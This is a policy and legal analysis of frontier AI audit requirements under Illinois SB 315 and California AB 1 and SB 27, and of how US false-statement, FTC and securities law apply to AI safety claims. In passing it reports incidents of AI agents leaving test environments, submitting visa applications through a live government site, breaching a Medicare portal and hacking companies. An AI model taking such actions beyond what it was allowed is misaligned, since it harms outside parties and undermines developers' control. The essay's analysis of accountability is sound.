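From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The audit under Illinois SB 315 covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on new models. An auditor who finds that the company ran every test it had promised can report full compliance even if the tests were poor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work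 as intended.

Section 10 also contains the bans on false statements, so the auditor must consider whether the company told the truth. Suppose the auditor visits the developer that announced "our tests found no danger" and left out its contractor's alarming result. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company's records should include the contractor's report, or at least the contractor's invoice. If the auditor concludes that the announcement was misleading, the audit report must describe the problem and the company's reasons for it.

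The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it must send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It could redact the biological finding on public safety grounds, perhaps rightly, but it would have to describe the kind of material it had removed and explain why. That description should be enough to prompt officials to ask for the report, but the act promises them only a redacted version. The legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, perhaps by subpoena, because it exempted such copies from the state's public records law.

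The required audit doesn't cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, which falls under Section 15. An auditor who came across an unreported incident might mention it as a failure of internal controls, but doesn't have to look for one. After the summer of 2026, leaving incident reporting out of the audit seems like a mistake.

The lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, but the act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no penalty under it. A developer that never hires an auditor risks the same $1 million penalty as one that lies. If an audit cost more than that, a company could save money in the first year by skipping it, although the Attorney General could seek $3 million the next time.

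Legislators softened the audit rules during negotiations. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, they clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency raised concerns. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report may not appear until 2029.

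### AB 1 would put evaluators inside the companies

AB 1 would have evaluators present while a company makes decisions about a model. An annual auditor has to reconstruct those decisions from records, often after the model is on sale. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the past year's incidents, most of which became public only because companies chose to report them. She argues that public accountability can't depend on companies' willingness to report.

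The bill would rewrite much of SB 53. The lower compute threshold in the table comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both bills. The other proposed terms come from Bauer-Kahan.

| | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a developer under the law | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
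| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Not clearly required | Required |
| Outside check | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services may issue them |

The spending test would cover the start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold almost nothing, which faces no penalties under SB 53. The new compute threshold would match the EU's. AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's losses of control. The emergency orders could require a company to disclose information about an incident. This would let the Office of Emergency Services ask follow-up questions and insist on answers, which it cannot do now.

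The evaluators are the largest change. The state would assign them to each large frontier developer, so a company could not choose a lenient one. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes them as third parties, which suggests that they would come from outside organizations rather than the state's own staff.

Bauer-Kahan's summary omits some important details: who would pay or supervise the evaluators, which records they could open, and who would receive their findings. If a company paid its evaluators directly, it could make work difficult for those it disliked, even if it could not dismiss them. The state could instead collect a fee from developers and pay the evaluators itself, much as New York and Illinois fund their supervision. A field experiment with factory auditors in India suggests that auditors report more honestly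 when the companies they audit do not pay them directly.

The Office of Emergency Services is the obvious body to supervise the evaluators, since it already receives confidential filings under SB 53 and would have the power to act on an urgent warning. If evaluators reported directly to the office, it would see their findings before the company's lawyers could redact them, an advantage Illinois officials will not have.

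The evaluators would need roughly the access that the AI Office has in mind for its own "embedded" evaluations. An evaluator at OpenAI who could read the monitoring logs might have noticed in July that agents were leaving their test environment. With only office access and the published framework, the evaluator would have learned about it from the news.

### SB 27 and the monthly compute reports

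Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is mainly an attempt to slow AI development. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill would limit the computing power companies may use to build self-improving AI systems and let the Office of Emergency Services restrict the deployment of models.

The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.

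Total computing use is among the easier claims to check, because chips leave purchase records, electricity bills and job logs. Checking how a company divides that use into categories is much harder. If a company trains a model to catch security flaws in code, it could count the work as risk reduction, as research, or as a future product. Today nobody has much reason to lie about this. Under SB 27, the classification could determine whether a company had reached its legal limit, so companies would have a strong incentive to call as much of their work as possible "safety". A rule against false statements would do little to prevent generous labels that a company could defend in good faith. The evaluators would need written definitions and access to the people who ran the jobs.

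Mowshowitz endorses both bills, although he expects legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1. He reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about limits based on shares of computing power.

Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both bills. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027, and the bills would then have to pass both houses and go to the new governor, Xavier Becerra.

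### Cost, security and the supply of auditors

The largest developers can easily afford an audit. The supervision fees could still irritate them, because so few companies would split the cost. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1.25 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first false statement. The cost objection is more serious for AB 1 because it covers more companies. A young company that spends $100 million a year on research and has few customers would have to pay for state evaluators as well as its own safety staff.

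Security is a better objection. Evaluators with access to a frontier developer's systems are attractive targets for spies and thieves, and every additional account gives attackers another way in. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. This is hard to reconcile with its requirement that auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require them to keep enough documentation for another auditor to check their work. The most sensible arrangement is probably to keep the auditor's working papers in a locked room at the company and bar the company from reading or deleting them.

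Qualified auditors would also be in short supply. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. If California assigned five evaluators to each of six companies, it would need 30 people, nearly as many as the AI Office has on its technical team. Illinois auditors, the AI Office and the companies would recruit from the same small group. The shortage is a good reason to phase in the requirement, as Illinois has done, but a weaker reason to drop it, because few people will train as auditors before anyone has to hire them.

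Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may also come to share its point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, moves them between sites for that reason. California could move evaluators between companies, though each move would take away someone who had learned how a company's systems worked.

Some critics would rather give disclosure more time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute, but a weaker one against the Illinois audit, which checks whether a company follows a framework that it wrote and can update.

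### One company, three states

The state laws already enacted seem closer to the "state-driven national standard" that Dougherty (2026) describes for Capitol News Illinois than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues see. California, New York and Illinois share the same definitions and nearly the same framework topics. Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three states together make up about 40% of the US AI market. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, so a company can work to the shorter deadline. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from adding rules of their own.

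AB 1 would disturb this arrangement. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier developer in California but not in the other two states. A larger company would have state-assigned evaluators in California and would still have to hire its own auditor for Illinois. The Illinois act accepts equivalent federal rules in place of its own if they include independent audits at least as strict, but it makes no such allowance for another state's law. A company could try to hire the organization California had assigned to it as its Illinois auditor. Using one team would save money and limit the number of people with access, but the company would then be paying the evaluators who were supposed to watch it.

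## General US law against lying to government, customers and investors

Congress has not passed a counterpart to SB 53, so a federal official who suspects an AI company of lying about safety must use laws that apply to every industry. Which law fits depends mostly on who received the false statement. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes lies to the government, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceiving customers, and securities law protects investors. These laws require very different proof of what the company knew. A prosecutor must show that someone lied knowingly, while the FTC can act even if the company believed its statements were true.

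### Lies to a federal agency

*18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, whose chapter on the offense draws on cases from many fields, lists five elements that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt: the defendant made a statement, the statement was false or fraudulent, it was material, the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, and the statement concerned an activity within the jurisdiction of the agency the defendant was addressing.

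The law applies even if the speaker was not under oath and was not legally required to make the statement. It therefore covers voluntary submissions, through which AI developers provide most of what the federal government knows about unreleased models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms. Every major American frontier developer now takes part voluntarily, and CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware.

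A developer that sent CAISI a false summary of its biology tests would probably fail if it argued that CAISI lacks "jurisdiction" because it cannot block a release. Courts read the word broadly enough to include an agency's power to investigate. They exclude only matters on the edge of the agency's official work, and testing models is central to CAISI's work.

The developer would have a slightly better argument about materiality, because prosecutors have to name a decision that the false statement could have influenced. CAISI does not license models, but it decides which dangers to test for and whether to warn the rest of the government. A false biology summary could affect both decisions.

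Nobody at the agency has to believe the statement, or even read it, for the lie to be a crime. This helps a short-staffed regulator, although the company is less likely to get caught if no official reads the file.

A blog post falls outside the law because the company addresses it to the public, even if someone at CAISI reads it. But the law can apply if the company sends the post to an agency as its answer to a question. California's attorney general complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas partly with blog posts. A company that answered a federal demand this way would be using the post as a document in a federal matter, and could be charged over a sentence it knew to be false.

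A false statement can also reach the government through a private company. The Department of Justice cites *United States v. Green* (1984), which concerned falsified test reports sent to a private firm building a nuclear power plant under federal regulation. A contractor that faked biology test results for an AI developer could face a similar charge if the developer passed them to CAISI, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the contractor knew a federal agency was involved. The charge would be much weaker if the developer never shared the results, because no federal agency supervises AI laboratories the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises reactors.

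For violating section 1001, an individual faces up to five years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to $500,000 or twice what anyone gained or lost through the offense, whichever is greater. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $500,000 is 0.005% of revenue. A fine based on gain could be far larger if a lie had let the company release a profitable model early, but CAISI cannot delay a release, so prosecutors would struggle to connect the profit to the lie. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent. Section 1001 also applies to the head of safety who signed the letter, whereas the EU's AI Act and SB 53 fine only companies.

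Prosecutors use the law regularly. TRAC, a project that compiles federal enforcement records, counts 190 convictions in the 2026 fiscal year, apparently up to March. Prosecutors can prove a statement was false with a single witness's testimony, so one engineer who was present may be enough.

The closest precedent for a false safety report is probably the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators of similar reactors how they had checked the lid of the reactor vessel for cracks. Relying partly on the company's answers, the Commission let Davis-Besse run until February 2002 instead of making the plant shut down for an inspection by the end of December. In March the plant's own workers found that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole almost through the lid. The Commission discovered the problem with the answers only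 because of that find. Juries later convicted two engineers over the answers, and both received probation. The operating company paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid a trial.

### Silence and the reporting duty that lapsed

A company that says nothing has not made a false statement, so prosecutors would have to charge it with concealing a material fact. That charge requires the company to have had a legal duty to disclose the fact, which the Department of Justice says must come from a federal statute, a regulation or a government form.

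Courts apply this rule strictly. David Safavian, chief of staff at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics lawyers about joining a golf trip to Scotland with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. Prosecutors said he had left out Abramoff's interest in doing business with the agency. A federal appeals court overturned his concealment convictions in 2008 because asking for advice had not obliged him to tell the lawyers everything. A developer that volunteers reassuring results from its own biology tests to CAISI but withholds a contractor's alarming results could use the same defense.

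For about 15 months the federal government did require some of this information. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training the largest models, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations, which SB 53 later used. While the order was in force, prosecutors would have had a much better concealment case against a developer that left the contractor's test out of its report. The department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

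In October 2026 the Trump administration tried to bring back part of the duty. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the announcement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

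An announcement by a task force is neither a statute nor a regulation, so it probably cannot support a concealment charge. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. They give two examples of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper had asked for comment.

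A government form might support a concealment charge where the announcement does not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. If that process includes a form with the instruction "list every incident since your last report", a company that fills it in and leaves one out could face such a charge. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a company that thinks the government has no right to ask may decline to answer but may not lie.

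### Ambiguous questions and honest mistakes

Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one in Zurich, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true and the questioner should have pressed him. Appeals courts have applied the same defense to section 1001. One reversed the conviction of a woman who had truthfully denied committing any offense on a list, although she had committed a similar offense that was not listed.

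A form question about "data theft, injuries and damage to property" would have the same weakness, because a developer could truthfully answer "none" after its agents escaped from a test but took nothing.

The Supreme Court similarly held in *Thompson v. United States* (2025) that a ban on false statements to certain financial institutions does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 is broader because it also covers "fraudulent" statements, so a prosecutor could still argue that "our tests found no danger" was a fraud on CAISI even if it was literally true. The prosecutor would have a much safer case if the statement was outright false.

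When an answer is true on one reading of a question and false on another, courts usually let the charge go to the jury, which decides what the speaker meant. The prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the speaker understood the question in the sense that made the answer false. Suppose CAISI asks whether a model has ever "escaped containment", and an engineer says no because the model left its test environment but never left the company's network. A jury could easily doubt that the engineer understood "containment" to mean the test environment.

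Officials can prevent much of this by defining their terms. Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A question using this definition would cover the engineer's case, although the two sides could still dispute whether the actions were "significant".

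Honest and careless mistakes are not crimes under section 1001. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew both that the statement was false and that making it was, in a general sense, unlawful. Some appeals courts require less. Several also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, which would cover a manager who guessed what the contractor's email said and refused to open it for that reason.

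The visa applications show how much depends on what a person knew. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the White House task force called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent". But an AI model filled in the forms, and nothing public suggests that anyone at the company knew at the time. Unless someone did, prosecutors could hardly prove that anyone acted knowingly and willfully. Fischer and Presta describe a similar obstacle under the federal law against hacking, which requires proof of intentional access. But people choose the words when a company later describes the incident to a federal agency, so prosecutors may find it easier to punish a lie about a break-in than the break-in itself.

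This gives lawyers a reason to worry about candid written records. Hoefer notes that a useful incident report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a prosecutor or plaintiff wants to know. A company that fears section 1001 may check its statements more carefully, or it may tell its engineers to write less down.

### What the FTC counts as deception

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

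A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, and if it says that "tests show" something, its tests must be good enough to show it. This rule covers claims based on weak tests, which section 1001 almost never covers. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and the FTC alleged that Workado had developed the model only for academic writing. The FTC did not have to prove that Workado knew the 98% figure was wrong.

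The FTC has applied the same approach to claims about physical safety. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv had overstated how well the AI-based scanners it sold to schools detected weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

Claims about catastrophic risk are less clearly material to customers. A school that buys a scanner wants it to find knives, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care whether a stranger could use it to make a pathogen. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, since companies seldom advertise things that don't help to sell the product. The developer could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that its customers ignore system cards. This would be harder with business customers, who give agents access to their files and email and may well choose a supplier because it says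 its agents are under control.

The law is also limited to statements made to customers. A false answer in a confidential letter to CAISI does not deceive a consumer, and an executive's essay on AI policy is probably not advertising.

The FTC has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and it could do the same with a broken safety promise. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The FTC would have a decent case against a company that told customers "we follow the Accord" while skipping the audits it had agreed to.

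### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents. The agency had begun the investigation in the summer. A spokesperson later confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

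The FTC sent these subpoenas, called civil investigative demands, on 14 October. Curi reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Officials can use the incident records and marketing materials to check what each company was telling customers in the weeks when its agents were getting out.

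Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers or testimony under oath. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

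The FTC cannot fine a company simply for an evasive reply, whereas the European Commission can under Article 101. But section 1001 covers a knowing lie to the FTC, because the agency's investigation is plainly within federal jurisdiction. If the FTC asked an executive what evidence supported a sentence in a 2025 blog post, section 1001 would apply to the answer even though it did not apply to the post.

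The FTC's main weakness in deception cases is its limited power to recover money. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not use its usual route into federal court to recover money for consumers. For a first offense under the general ban, it normally gets an order requiring the company to stop. It can seek refunds after completing a case before its own judges, a process that can take years, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

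Penalties become serious when a company breaks an FTC order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count separately, so a false claim that breached an order and stayed on a website for a year could cost the company about $19 million. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking a 2011 order. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that isn't under an order if it knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against someone else, but no such order covers frontier AI safety claims.

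An FTC order can forbid further false statements and also require a company to change its practices. In data security cases, the FTC has often made companies adopt a security program and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years, and its orders usually last 20 years. A similar order for an AI developer could require the kind of outside check that SB 53 does not, although it would bind only that company. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

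Anthropic also told them that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the White House task force, so the agency is close to the administration's disputes with AI companies. If developers came to believe the FTC chose its targets for political reasons, they would have less to gain from being honest. So far, the FTC has sent document demands to both leading companies.

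State attorneys general can fill part of the gap, since many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first violation. A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Securities fraud

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 statute, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important.

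The speaker must have intended to deceive or, in most courts, have been extremely reckless about the truth; carelessness is not enough. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and it can seek penalties and the return of profits. For willful violations, prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $25 million for a company, 50 times the basic maximum fine under section 1001.

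The rule also covers private companies, because a start-up that sells shares to a venture fund is selling securities. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Most of the SEC's cases about AI have involved exaggeration of this kind. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 for unsupported claims about their use of AI, though the SEC brought those cases under rules for advisers. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how much human help its AI system for taking drive-through orders needed, but it imposed no penalty. An investigator can disprove a claim like Presto's by finding the people who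 do the work. To prove that a frontier developer lied about biological risk, the SEC would need the test records and someone who understood them.

Safety claims also tend to be opinions or predictions. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker does not hold it, or omits facts that undercut the basis investors would expect it to have. For example, an investor who reads "we believe our model is safe" would expect the company to have considered its contractor's findings. Many courts have applied this reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are usually too general to support a lawsuit.

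A 1995 law protects public companies from investor lawsuits over predictions, such as "our next model will meet our safety standards at launch", if the company attached specific warnings or the investors cannot show that the speaker knew the prediction was false.

Companies can also usually stay silent without breaking these laws. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but its two months of silence about Gemini's break-ins would not by itself be fraud. If Google had claimed during that time that none of its models had ever attacked an outside system, an investor would have had grounds to sue. The investor would still have to show that the break-ins were important to a company of Alphabet's size.

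In 2018 Alphabet found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, and kept it quiet. In its next quarterly reports, the company stated that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, which is 350 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

However, shareholder lawsuits are a poor way to discover a lie. Congress requires investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent to deceive before they can demand the company's internal documents. Investors usually get those facts from a leak, a journalist or a regulator. The Google+ case began after a newspaper reported the flaw.

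### After a developer files to sell shares

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public brought its safety claims under stricter rules. In October 2026 it published its Form S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before its first public sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The risks section takes up about 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives its length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

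A long filing can still lack candor about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly ordinary. Companies have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, because each warning makes it harder for an investor to complain later. But a general warning does not excuse a specific falsehood. A company may be misleading investors if it writes that its models "could" escape from a test when it knows they already have and has told nobody.

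Once the SEC allows a share sale to go ahead, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for a material falsehood in the company's filing, even if everyone involved believed it. Investors usually do not have to prove that they relied on the falsehood. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably. The 1995 statutory protection for predictions does not apply to a first public sale, but judges have developed a similar rule for predictions with clear warnings.

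The banks' liability may be the most useful part for AI safety, because it gives someone outside the developer a financial reason to check its claims. A bank's lawyers can ask for every outside evaluation of the developer's models and compare the list with the draft filing, which would give them a good chance of finding the contractor's report. They could not easily judge whether a biology test was good without hiring one of the few people who can.

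After the sale, the company must file quarterly and annual reports, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that these contain no material falsehoods. An executive who willfully certifies a report that breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. Both executives therefore have a reason to question the head of safety closely before certifying each report.

Even public companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. A 2023 SEC rule requires them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the definition covers threats to the company's own systems and data. A break-in at another business by a company's AI agent would not count unless it also endangered the company's own systems. A danger to the public may also not be material to investors if the people at risk could never sue the company,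 since it may then have little effect on the share price.

### One sentence in three documents

Suppose again that a developer's own biology tests find no danger but its contractor's test finds a serious one. The head of safety reads the contractor's report and then writes, "No test of this model has found a serious biological risk." The company puts her sentence in a submission to CAISI, on its product page and in the filing for its first public sale of shares.

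She could go to prison over the copy at CAISI, because her statement is false, she knew it was, and CAISI might have tested the model differently had it known the truth. Prosecutors would need the contractor's report and proof that she had read it. If she had written "our tests found no serious biological risk", they would probably have no case, because that statement is literally true and she had no duty to mention the contractor.

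On the product page, both versions would be deceptive if customers cared about the subject. The FTC would not have to prove that she had read anything. But the company would probably receive only an order to stop, and could keep the money it had earned in the meantime.

The filing exposes the company to the greatest financial liability. Buyers of the shares could sue under Section 11 without proving what she knew. Her knowledge would also help them prove fraud under Rule 10b-5. But they could recover only their losses on the shares, so they would recover nothing if the price did not move when the truth came out.

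The outcomes change if nobody lied. The table assumes that the claim is material and that the contractor's test exists only in the first two rows.

| What went wrong | Submission to CAISI (section 1001) | Product page (FTC Act) | Statement to investors (Rule 10b-5) | Filing for a first public sale (Section 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Crime | Deceptive | Fraud | Company liable |
| Misleading omission | Probably no crime without a duty to disclose | Deceptive | Fraud if intentional or extremely reckless | Company liable |
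| Honest error, such as faulty grading software | No crime | Deceptive | No fraud unless extremely reckless | Company liable |
| Weak test, accurately reported | No crime | Deceptive if the test could not support the claim | Fraud if the company knew that the claim misled, or was extremely reckless about it | Company liable if the claim misled investors about what the test could show |
| Stale result | No crime if the statement was true when the company sent it | Deceptive while the claim stays on the page | Fraud if the company repeats the claim knowing that it no longer holds | Depends on whether the claim was true when the filing took effect |

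SB 53's bans on false statements excuse mistakes that are honest and reasonable, which makes them stricter than section 1001 but more lenient than the FTC Act. Prosecutors can also bring other charges against a company that deceives a safety regulator, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, which they brought against Boeing.

Using the same sentence everywhere at least keeps a company's statements consistent. Companies are more likely to write cautiously for investors and confidently for customers, because warnings protect them in a filing but reduce sales on a product page. If a filing warns that the developer's tests may fail to detect dangerous abilities, while the product page promises that "rigorous testing" has ruled them out, an FTC lawyer can see the conflict without examining the model or the company's records.

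## Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing: false information given to regulators and how it came out

Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing each gave a regulator false or incomplete information, although doing so was already punishable by law. None of the regulators noticed at the time. Facebook's own plans for a new product exposed it two years later. University researchers exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on ordinary roads. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that Boeing had misled learned the truth only after an airliner crashed.

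### Facebook said it could not match accounts

In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could link a person's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts, which would let it use WhatsApp data to sell advertising. Facebook wrote in its application that it had no reliable automatic way to do this. It repeated the claim in September in reply to a formal request for information, and the Commission approved the deal on 3 October.

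Officials had little more than a month for the whole review. To check the claim, they would have needed engineers who understood both companies' systems.

Facebook risked a fine of up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer. The EU introduced that limit in 2004 to replace a maximum of €50,000, and the Commission had not fined anyone under the new rule before Facebook, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017).

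According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the false information came to light before WhatsApp announced in August 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The usual account dates the discovery to that announcement. On 30 June 2016 Facebook sent the Commission a paper about planned product improvements, which relied on a form of user matching that, Facebook wrote, "was not widely available in 2014". Four weeks later the Commission demanded information and told Facebook it suspected the 2014 answers had been misleading. Facebook handed over internal documents in August.

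Facebook had to contradict its earlier claim to sell the feature it had called impossible. An AI developer could expose itself in the same way if it told a regulator that its model couldn't write working software exploits and later advertised that skill to security firms. But a developer would never advertise that its model can help someone make a pathogen, so false statements about the most dangerous abilities are the least likely to come out this way.

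The Commission concluded that the matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. On 18 May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, an amount that the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) called "proportionate and deterrent". The fine was about 0.6% of the agreed price for WhatsApp. It could have been roughly twice as high, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*, but Facebook had cooperated. The company admitted negligence and waived its right to a hearing. The Commission described the conduct as "at least negligent", so it did not have to prove that anyone had lied. Negligence is also enough for a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act.

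The merger stood despite the fine. The Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017) notes, but the approval did not depend on Facebook's claim. In 2014 officials had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match accounts, and had decided that the deal would still not harm competition. This is a good habit for any regulator that cannot check what it is told. An official who cannot test a developer's safeguards can ask whether the model would be acceptable if they failed. If it would not be, the claim that the safeguards work is the one that most needs checking.

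### Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

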